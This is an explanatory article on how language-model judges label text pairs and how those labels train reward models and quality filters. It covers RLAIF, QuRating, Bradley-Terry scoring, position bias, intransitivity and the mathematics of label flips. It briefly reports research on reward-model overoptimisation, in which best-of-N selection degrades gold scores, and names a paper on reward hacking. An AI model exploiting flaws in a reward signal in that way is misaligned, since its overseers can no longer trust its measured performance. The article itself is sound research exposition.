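# Noisy preference labels from language models and the scoring models trained on them

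## How language-model judgements become a scoring model

Given two texts and a question such as "which has more educational value?", a language model can pick one. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and its recorded answer for one pair is a preference label. Thousands of such labels can train a scoring model, a second and usually much smaller model that reads a single text and returns a number. A scoring model is called a reward model when researchers use its scores to train an AI system or select its outputs, and a quality filter when they use its scores to choose which documents enter a training set.

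A scoring model is built mainly to save computation. A judge compares documents in pairs, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, while the scoring model reads each document once. However, judges sometimes contradict themselves or pick the worse text, and the scoring model learns from those labels too.

### Where the practice came from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Collecting the human comparisons is the slow and expensive part. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of them with a language model's judgements. The team at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for avoiding harmful answers, drew one at random for each pair of answers, and had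 a language model choose the answer that fitted it better. This gave 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Because that reward model learned from both kinds of label, the experiment could not show how AI labels compare with human ones on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran that comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They trained one system on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to rank the results. People preferred the AI-labelled system's summaries to those of a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time, and the human-labelled system's 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-labelled system's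 responses were rated harmless, against 76% of the human-labelled system's.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes AI feedback as now a default method in the later stages of training language models. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. Companies still pay for human data, and many regard it as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, but it is a useful warning against assuming that all label errors are random and will average out.

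### QuRating, step by step

The same technique works on documents that were not written in response to a prompt. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used it to choose text for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns by predicting text. The criteria were writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs.

They first sampled 250,000 pairs from 500,000 web documents, books, papers and code files, and cut each text to a snippet of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For every pair and every criterion, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, which text had more of that quality. They used pairwise choices because the model was better at comparing texts than at grading them. In a small trial with ten documents that the researchers had ranked by style, the ranking from pairwise choices had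 a correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' ranking, compared with 0.61 for the ranking from marks out of ten.

The judge tended to favour a text for its position in the prompt, so the team showed each pair in both orders. They sampled 20 answers and averaged them. If 16 of the 20 favour text B, the average is 0.8. This average is a soft label, which gives the probability that the judge prefers B, whereas a hard label would record only that B won. In their harmlessness experiments, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones when the judge answered without writing out its reasoning first. They suspected that this was because the judge's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that choices it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time.

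The labels cost $2,820 in total, or roughly 0.3 cents per pair for each criterion. Content filters blocked a small number of queries, which left 245,657 labelled pairs. Wettig and colleagues then dropped every label between 0.25 and 0.75, reasoning that such labels contain little information about quality and may reflect only the order of the texts. This removed between a quarter and a third of the pairs, depending on the criterion.

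They trained a scoring model of 1.3 billion parameters on the remaining labels, starting from an existing small language model and adding four outputs, one per criterion. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the judge between 93.5% and 95.1% of the time. The test also left out low-confidence labels, so agreement on all pairs would presumably be lower.

The finished model scored 260 billion tokens of text in 520 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The team used the scores to select 30 billion tokens, trained new language models on the selections, and tested them on ten tasks. Taking only the top-scoring documents gave a narrow selection and made the new models worse at predicting ordinary text, so the team preferred to sample documents at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of selection. Selecting for educational value this way raised average accuracy from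 44.9% to 46.7%. A model trained on 50% more text, chosen at random without using the scores, reached 46.8%.

Selecting for writing style raised the average by only 0.1 points, even though the scoring model reproduced the judge's verdicts on style slightly better than those on educational value. A scoring model can therefore reproduce a judge's verdicts well on a criterion that is of little use for selection. The new language models also had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Wettig and colleagues leave open whether the gains carry over to larger models.

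### From labels to scores

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the score s is the logarithm of the strength, as Lambert shows, the rule becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = s(A) − s(B).

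Δ is the score gap, and the function on the right is the logistic function. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores. The formula also ranks all texts on a single scale from worst to best. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

Training adjusts the model so that its predicted probabilities come close to the labels. Let p be the predicted probability that A wins and y the label, which is 1 or 0 if hard and anything between if soft. The logistic loss for the pair is

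loss = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

If A currently scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.731. The loss is −ln(0.731), about 0.313, with a hard label for A, and −ln(0.269), about 1.313, with a hard label for B. With a soft label of 0.8 in favour of A, the loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313, about 0.513.

A label pushes on the gap with a force that depends on the difference y − p. In this example, a hard label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.269, and a hard label for B narrows it with a force of 0.731, nearly three times as much. A single mistaken label therefore pushes harder than a single correct one when the model already favours the correct answer. The forces balance when about 73 in 100 labels on pairs of this kind are for A. The soft label of 0.8 widens the gap with a force of only 0.069, since the prediction is already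 close to 0.8.

### One set of weights for every text

In the classical Bradley-Terry model, each item has its own score, fitted from its own comparisons, much as a chess player has a rating. QuRating could not have fitted scores this way because it has 250,000 pairs drawn from 500,000 documents, so each document appears in about one comparison. A document's score would depend on a single judgement, and nothing would link its pair to any other. Hard labels would make the problem worse, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

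The scoring model instead computes each text's score from its words, using the same weights for all texts. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Edu-QuRating*, a successor project for teaching material, that their model has no separate parameter for each training document. Training on one pair changes the score of every text with similar features, including texts that no judge compared.

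Label errors also shift the scoring model's weights. If the judge wrongly prefers a vague essay to a clear explanation of fractions, that label shifts the weights a little in favour of vague essays, but hundreds of other pairs in which clear explanations win will shift them back. If the judge instead tends to favour any text that mentions schools, each affected label moves the weights in the same direction, and further pairs from the same judge reinforce the mistake. Something like this may have happened in QuRating. Wettig and colleagues noticed that some highly rated documents were about schools and universities but didn't teach the reader anything. They suggest a better prompt or a stronger judge as the remedy, which would mean the labels were at fault, but they did not test this.

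Much of the scoring model's ability to extend a verdict from one text to another came from what the underlying language model had already learned about language, rather than from the labels. When the team trained the same scoring model from random starting weights, its agreement with the judge fell to between 85% and 88%.

### Agreement with whom?

A claim that a scoring model is "95% accurate" is incomplete without the reference the model was compared against. Three references are common, and high agreement with one does not guarantee high agreement with the others.

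QuRating's scoring model picks the judge's winner on over 93% of held-out pairs. This judge agreement measures how well the small model has copied the large one, including its errors. A scoring model that always favours the longer text will do very well on this test if the judge does so too.

Human agreement is the share of held-out pairs on which a judge or a scoring model picks the winner that people chose. Wettig and colleagues checked their judge on pairs with an obvious difference, such as featured Wikipedia articles against spam, and it matched their own choices on 92% to 98% of them. Agreement is lower on ordinary material. Lee and colleagues' best judge matched human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs, even though they had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident. Agreement of 100% is not a realistic expectation on that dataset, because its annotators agreed with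 one another only 73% to 77% of the time.

A scoring model's agreement with its judge only loosely constrains its agreement with people. If a scoring model agrees with its judge on 95% of pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 78% of the same pairs, the scoring model could agree with people on anywhere from 73% to 83% of them. This is because each time the scoring model reverses the judge, on the remaining 5% of pairs, it either corrects an error or adds one.

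Lee and colleagues measured human agreement for both the AI judge and the reward models trained on its labels. The reward models reached 74.2% on summaries, 67.8% on helpful dialogue and 69.7% on harmless dialogue, in each case below a reward model trained on human labels. On summaries, the judge reached 76.1% with a plain prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. But the reward model trained on the plain prompt's labels agreed with people more often than the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels, 77.9% against 74.2%. People still preferred the summaries of the system trained with the reward model from the detailed prompt. This comparison covered only two systems, but it shows that human agreement on held-out pairs can rank reward models in the wrong order for training a system.

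Human choices are too few and too inconsistent for experiments that need to measure errors exactly, so researchers use a gold scorer, a model whose scores they treat as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller models on the labels. They then generated many answers to a question, kept the one that the small model rated highest (a procedure called best-of-N), and checked its gold score. As the number of answers increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

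The gold scorer's judgements count as correct by definition, even when they are mistaken, so these experiments cannot show whether people would approve of the winning answers. Their advantage is that the experimenter controls the label errors and knows exactly how many there are. In the basic setup, the answer with the higher gold score always wins the comparison, so the only errors are those the experimenter adds.

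## The ways a language model's preference labels are inconsistent

Without a gold scorer, researchers have no list of a judge's errors, but they can find some by looking for labels that contradict each other, such as different winners for the same two texts. Researchers have measured several kinds of contradiction, as well as how often judges disagree with people. The published rates range from almost zero to more than three-quarters of pairs, and much of that variation comes from the choice of pairs.

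### Different answers on repeated runs

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so a model can give different preference labels when asked the same question twice. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, but small numerical differences in the provider's computers can still change the result.

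In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, but few pairs were near this average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three in ten pairs got the same verdict all 50 times. For 28% of pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

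Two runs disagree more often than the frequency of the less common verdict might suggest. If a judge gives the less common of two verdicts 20% of the time, two independent runs have a 32% chance of disagreeing (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

This was a hard test because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. The answer order also varied at random between runs, so some of the disagreement reflects order rather than chance. In a smaller trial, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

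Small changes to the texts can also change the labels. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos and informal spelling to passages and asked four judges whether each passage supported a stereotyped conclusion about one of two people. At a realistic level of noise, about 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts changed, against up to 12.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The task was classification rather than pairwise choice, so these rates may not carry over to preference labels. Across the four judges, noise turned neutral verdicts into biased ones far more often than the reverse, so errors of this kind would not average out.

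### Order inconsistency

Order inconsistency is a change of verdict when the judge sees the same two texts in the opposite order. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes, exactly one of the two verdicts can then be right. This puts a floor under the flip rate, ε, which is the share of labels that name the wrong winner, measured against a stated reference. Suppose that swapping the texts changes the verdict on 30% of pairs, and that each label comes from one order chosen at random. Mistakes on those pairs alone then make about 15% of all labels wrong. Pairs on which the judge picks the wrong text in both orders add to this. (Many papers use "flip rate" for the order changes themselves, which is a different quantity.)

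Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, judge pairs of summaries in both orders. The large model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random choices would do so on 50%, so the smallest model's verdicts were not merely noisy. When it chose the same position twice, it chose the second position 99% of the time. The large model favored the first position, choosing it in 94% of such cases. Smaller models also agreed with people less often, with agreement of 78.0% for the large model, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the smallest.

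Newer models still have this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Their judges could also declare a tie, and a tie in one order with a win in the other counted as inconsistent, so these rates are not directly comparable with PaLM 2's. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-4B was more consistent than Llama3-8B despite having half as many parameters.

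For the main test, the team collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 judges compare every pair of answers in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set but from a single model in the hard set, so the hard set's answers were much more alike. The rate of inconsistent pairs more than doubled on the hard set for 12 of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
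|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures need care. A different person saw each order, so they measure disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

Language models seem to judge more consistently when they reason before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge was order-inconsistent on 16.6% of pairs when it answered directly and on 8.7% when it reasoned first. Both rates are far below the 44.4% that Feng and colleagues measured for a Qwen model of the same size. The two studies used slightly different model versions, but they also used different pairs,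 and Jayarao and colleagues' benchmark sets a good answer against a rejected one. An order-inconsistency rate therefore applies to a judge on a particular set of pairs.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 20% of pairs of school reading passages and 27% of pairs of student essays when the order was swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several of the strongest then available, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert verdicts. The first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

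A judge's net lean toward one position gives a minimum for its order inconsistency. Each position wins once across the two orders of a consistent pair, so the lean comes only from inconsistent pairs, where the same position wins twice. Leaving ties aside, the share of inconsistent pairs must therefore be at least double the lean, which means at least 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.6% for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be much higher, because inconsistent pairs that favour the first position cancel those that favour the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lean of only 0.002 in this test, but Feng and colleagues found it inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones.

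### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge whose preferences run in a circle is intransitive. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's reliability by counting circles of three, called circular triads. Suppose a judge compares four essays and prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, and all three to D. Of the four possible triples, only A, B, C is circular, because D comes last in each of the others.

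For larger groups, it is quicker to count circular triads from each text's number of wins. In every triple without a circle, exactly one text beats both of the others, and a text with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these numbers for all the texts gives the number of triples without a circle, and the rest are circular. In the example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, which leaves one circular triad out of four.

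Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. Four texts allow at most two, so the one circular triad here gives a ζ of 0.5. A judge with no circular triads has a ζ of 1. In a large group of texts, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, which is also the average share that coin tosses would produce, so a judge that tosses coins has a ζ near 0.

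In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to decisions about people. They asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular. They also ran each model twice and compared the rankings. The Llama model had the fewest circular triples on all four datasets, while the Qwen model's rankings were the most repeatable. They conclude that consistency within a run and stability between runs are separate qualities. The evidence that Qwen's rankings are the most repeatable is thin, though, because on two of the datasets it led the runner-up by only about 0.001 in rank correlation.

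Some circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, arise by chance even if a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If three texts have scores of 0, 1 and 2, independent verdicts on the three pairs form a circle about 13% of the time. A circle in a set of hard labels is therefore weak evidence that the judge's underlying preferences are circular.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use a broader definition that includes ties. They show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. A set of answers then violates transitivity in either of two cases:

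- A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C.

They measured the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. Across four judges, it ranged from 7% to 32% for sets of four and from 15% to 55% for sets of five, with Llama-3.1-70B the most consistent and Llama-3.2-3B the least. GPT-4o's rates were 12% and 24%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower ones from the triage decisions, because a set of five answers contains ten triples and is counted if any of them has a violation.

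Most of the violations involved ties. This is unsurprising, because a judge may be unable to separate A from B or B from C and still see correctly that A is better than C. Brocai and Becker also recorded order disagreements as ties. With this rule, strict circles rounded to 0.0% of triples for all six of their judges, while violations with two ties and a winner made up between 4% and 29%. The overall rate of violations correlated strongly with the rate of order inconsistency (0.93).

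Much of the intransitivity in these papers is order inconsistency that the researchers have counted a second time. The data from Feng and colleagues also point to this. They calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question, two for each of 15 pairs, would have to change to give a coherent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.08. But 25% of its pairs were order-inconsistent, so 3.75 changes were needed just to make the two orders agree.

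Some of the inconsistency may also come from judges shifting their criteria from one pair to the next. Feng and colleagues infer this from a test in which a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair. Order inconsistency fell by 16.1% and the number of necessary changes by 11.0%.

### Ratings that contradict choices

A judge can also grade each text separately, and the grades often conflict with its pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues count a conflict if the text with the higher grade does not win the comparison, or if two texts have equal grades and the judge picks a winner. When the models graded on a five-point scale, conflicts occurred on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B.

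Rounding explains some of the conflicts, but probably not all of them. Two good answers may both get 4 out of 5 even though the judge can tell which is better. When the team used a 100-point scale and averaged the grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, Llama-3.1-70B's conflicts fell from 23% to 15%.

A model's grades conflict with its choices much more often when the answers are alike. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-5-Chat's grades matched its choices on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to the order of the answers, but its grades and choices matched less often, at 68.5% and 32.5%. The two judges in Yagubyan's study gave the paired answers average grades that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, but still often chose a winner.

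### Disagreement with people

Norman and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with expert human choices on MT-Bench. On pairs where the experts did not see a tie, the 21 judges matched the experts between 78.8% and 85.1% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 83.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, reached 84.8%.

Over two years, language model judges have improved greatly at choosing between answers when one is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, which has 350 such items, GPT-4o chose correctly on 66.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%. Judges have hardly improved at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, probably because people disagree with one another about such replies.

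Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement flatters judges because some of it would occur by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 84.9% came with a kappa of only 0.51. The correction is reasonable, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. If two texts are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

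### Does it matter where the contradictions fall?

Brocai and Becker argue that overall rates of inconsistency make judges look worse than they are, because contradictions occur mainly in pairs of similar quality, and those pairs matter least for recovering a ranking.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two texts are 0.2 points apart, the worse one wins about 45% of the time, so a changed verdict is ordinary noise. If they are 3 points apart, the worse one wins less than 5% of the time, so a changed verdict suggests that the judge has misjudged at least one of the texts. Over many comparisons, chance upsets between close texts largely cancel, but errors on pairs that are far apart squeeze the scores together, because nearly all of them push good texts down and bad texts up.

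One simulation compared judges that agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where the disagreements fell. Judges whose errors fell on pairs far apart in the true ranking recovered that ranking much less accurately. The gap narrowed at higher levels of agreement, so the effect is probably smaller for strong judges.

They then tested six small judges on 200 reading passages, which teachers had compared for difficulty, and 200 graded student essays. The judges contradicted themselves more often on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of the closest quarter of passage pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter. But "mainly" is a little strong, because the published rates imply that the closest quarter accounted for only 29% to 45% of each judge's order inconsistencies on the passages.

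Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of passage pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%, yet their rankings correlated similarly with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The second correlation was not statistically significant.

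However, twelve data points from six judges are not enough to show that the overall rate is uninformative. On the essays, the overall rate puts the judges in nearly the right order of ranking accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but on the passages the correlation is only 0.37. The data support far-pair consistency as the better guide, but it is harder to measure because someone must first establish which pairs are far apart.

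Judges were less consistent on similar texts in both Feng and colleagues' easy and hard sets and Brocai and Becker's close and far pairs. Pokharel and colleagues inferred from a less direct test that a judge's noise does not depend on how far apart two items are, which would undermine the whole argument. Their comparison does not support this. In their Bradley-Terry simulation, the share of circular triads fell as the number of items grew, but with real judges it stayed constant. Each new item in the simulation extended the range of quality, whereas the real tests drew random subsets from one fixed group. The expected share of circular triads in a random subset is the same as in the full group, whatever the noise is like.

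How much close pairs matter depends on how the scores are used. A quality filter that separates clear explanations from spam relies mostly on far pairs, but a reward model that picks the best of many answers from one language model has to separate texts that are nearly equal. Feng and colleagues designed their hard set to imitate this. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

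### Consistent and wrong

Judges that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges Feng and colleagues tested, order inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with errors on a benchmark with known answers. A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong some of the time, but a consistent judge can still make errors.

A judge that always prefers the longer text would be consistent, but wrong whenever the shorter text is better. It would give the same verdict on every run, whichever text came first. Its preferences would never form a circle, because texts can be ranked by length, and if it graded texts by word count, its grades would never conflict with its choices. A scoring model trained on its labels would learn to reward length.

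Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in real judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but they also had the strongest position biases, at 0.192 and 0.125. Swapping the order of the texts can reveal a position bias but not a preference for length, because the swap doesn't change how long each text is.

Researchers have to change the texts or compare the verdicts with an outside reference to find a judge's preference for length. Jayarao and colleagues had another model make the worse answer wordier and checked whether their 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. The judge kept it 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with reasoning. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. A judge may therefore show little preference for length across ordinary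 answers and still change its verdict when the worse answer is padded.

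## What random label errors do to fitted scores

A judge that prefers longer texts makes errors that all favor the longer text. The simplest alternative is a judge whose errors don't depend on the texts, so that every label has the same chance of naming the wrong winner, independently of the others. No real judge behaves quite like this, but the case can be solved exactly, and the solution shows which kinds of error in the fitted scores can be reduced by collecting more labels.

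### When the better text still wins

Let p be the probability that a clean label, one without such an error, names A as the winner, and let ε be the flip rate. A recorded label can name A in two ways. Either the clean label was for A and no flip occurred, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the clean label was for B and a flip occurred, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives the observed probability

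q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses the same formula for classification in general. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

When ε is below 0.5, q is on the same side of 0.5 as p, so the text that wins most clean comparisons also wins most noisy ones. With ε = 0.2, for example, a text that wins 60% of clean comparisons wins 56% of noisy ones. At ε = 0.5 the labels are completely random, and above that the text that loses most clean comparisons wins most noisy ones.

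A flip rate of 80% produces the same labels as a flip rate of 20% with all the scores reversed, so nobody can estimate ε from the labels alone without assuming that it is below one half. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) notes this limit for its own estimate of a flip rate.

Here, ε is measured against the clean label, which is already random under the Bradley-Terry model. If A scores 2 points more than B, the clean label is still B about 12% of the time, and such upsets become rarer as the gap widens. Flips resemble recording errors and are equally common on every pair. In this example, a 20% flip rate raises the share of labels for B from 12% to 27%.

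The formula also holds only when flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general version with two rates. Suppose a judge wrongly picks the first text in 30% of the cases where the second should win, and the second in 10% of the cases where the first should win. The first text's observed probability of winning is then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p. A first text that should win 40% of the time therefore wins 54% of the time. Showing the texts in random order averages the two rates and restores the original formula, with ε = 0.2.

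Flip rates that vary across pairs are harder to correct than uniform ones. An average of 20% could mean 10% on four-fifths of the pairs and 60% on the remaining fifth. On that fifth, the wrong text wins most comparisons, and more labels from the same judge only make the error more certain. *CleanRM* (2026), which lets the flip rate vary between responses, describes a reward model in this position as memorising corrupted feedback, but "memorising" is slightly misleading because the model is learning the majority label.

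### Gaps that no longer add up

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two items equals the log-odds that one beats the other, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that it wins. Random label flips move the observed win probability, q, closer to one half, which shrinks the fitted gap. Some gaps shrink by a larger factor than others, so their relative sizes also change.

Suppose three texts A, B and C have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. A clean label prefers B to C with probability 0.881. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2, this falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881, or 0.728, and the log-odds fall from 2 to about 0.99. The figures for A and B are the same, because their scores also differ by 2. For A and C, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.789 and the log-odds from 4 to about 1.32.

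For any set of scores, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the two adjacent gaps. The clean gaps satisfy this, since 2 + 2 = 4. With noisy labels, the log-odds of the two adjacent pairs sum to 1.97, but those of A and C are 1.32, so no scores can reproduce all three noisy probabilities, even with unlimited labels.

However bad C is, flips alone make it win about 20% of its comparisons with A, so the observed probability that A wins can't exceed 0.8, and the log-odds can't exceed ln(4), about 1.39. Flips multiply small score gaps by roughly 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, and keep large gaps from exceeding that log-odds limit.

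The fitted scores can't match all three win rates exactly. If the three pairs have equally many labels, the logistic loss is lowest when both adjacent gaps are about 0.79 and the outer gap is 1.58. The fitted model then gives the winner of each adjacent pair a 69% chance, although it wins 73% of the labels, and gives A an 83% chance against C, although A wins 79%. The order is still right. But without labels comparing A with C, both adjacent gaps would have been 0.99, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the judge labeled.

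This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge never compares A with C, and a fourth text, D, has a true score of 5 but is compared only with C. D's fitted score is then about 1.36 above C's, just under the ceiling. A's is 1.97 above C's, because that gap is the sum of two smaller ones, from A to B and from B to C. The model ranks A above D although D is better, and more labels on the same three pairs will not correct the order.

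Random label flips don't change the order of the fitted scores if every text is compared with every other equally often. The scores then rank texts by their share of wins, and flipping labels with probability ε < 1/2 turns each share w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which preserves the ranking. Drawing pairs at random comes close to this balance, which is a good reason to do it.

Much worse cases exist in theory. van Rooyen and colleagues discuss a 2010 result by Long and Servedio, who described data that a linear model could classify perfectly, but on which any amount of random label flipping reduces the same model, trained with the logistic loss or a similar one, to guessing. A model flexible enough to represent the noisy probabilities avoids this problem but needs more data. A scoring model can only partly avoid it, however large it is, because it gives each text a single number. Its log-odds for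 preferring A to B and B to C must therefore add up to its log-odds for preferring A to C, and random flipping breaks this relationship in the labels.

Random label errors probably do less harm in ordinary data. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider score gaps that are weighted sums of text features. They argue that if the features are spread evenly in all directions, random flips shrink the fitted weights without shifting weight to the wrong features. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion leaves every ranking unchanged.

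Their simulations are consistent with this. With a plain logistic fit, the error in the weights, as a fraction of their true size, was 0.16 without flips, 0.36 with 10% flips, 0.56 with 20%, 0.73 with 30% and 0.87 with 40%. Shrinkage by the near-tie factor alone would give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at the four flip rates, and larger gaps shrink further. Averaged over those four rates, the fitted weights pointed about 22 degrees away from the true ones, compared with 9 degrees for clean labels. Since random flips do not bias the direction of these weights, the extra angular error should come from noisier estimation, which more labels would reduce.

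### Noise that keeps its shape

Some random noise behaves differently from constant flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier labels by dividing every true gap by a number called the temperature. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time is then labelled correctly 75% of the time. The gaps of 2, 2 and 4 become 1, 1 and 2, and the first two still add up to the third. A scoring model can therefore fit these labels exactly, and only the scale of its scores changes.

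A constant flip rate of about 19% would also reduce a pair's correct labels from 90% to 75%. However, flips lower accuracy more than doubling the temperature does when the pair's scores are far apart. A pair with 99% correct labels falls to 91% when the temperature doubles, but to 81% with the flips.

The judges in Brocai and Becker's tests look more like the temperature model. If verdicts flipped independently 20% of the time, at least 32% of those on the farthest passage pairs would differ between the two orders, but only 4% did for GPT-5.4-mini. A constant flip rate therefore probably overstates the errors on far pairs, at least for errors that show up as contradictions.

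### The cost in labels

Flips also make each label less informative. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which compares how strongly the label's probability responds to a change in the gap with how random the label is:

information = (dq/dΔ)² / (q(1 − q)).

For a clean label, q is simply p. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and change the randomness from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q). The share of information that survives is therefore

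(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

At a tie, p and q are both one half and the last fraction equals 1, which leaves (1 − 2ε)². With ε = 0.2 this is 0.36, so it takes about 2.8 noisy labels to match one clean label. The number is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The loss is greater away from a tie. The table gives the figures for ε = 0.2.

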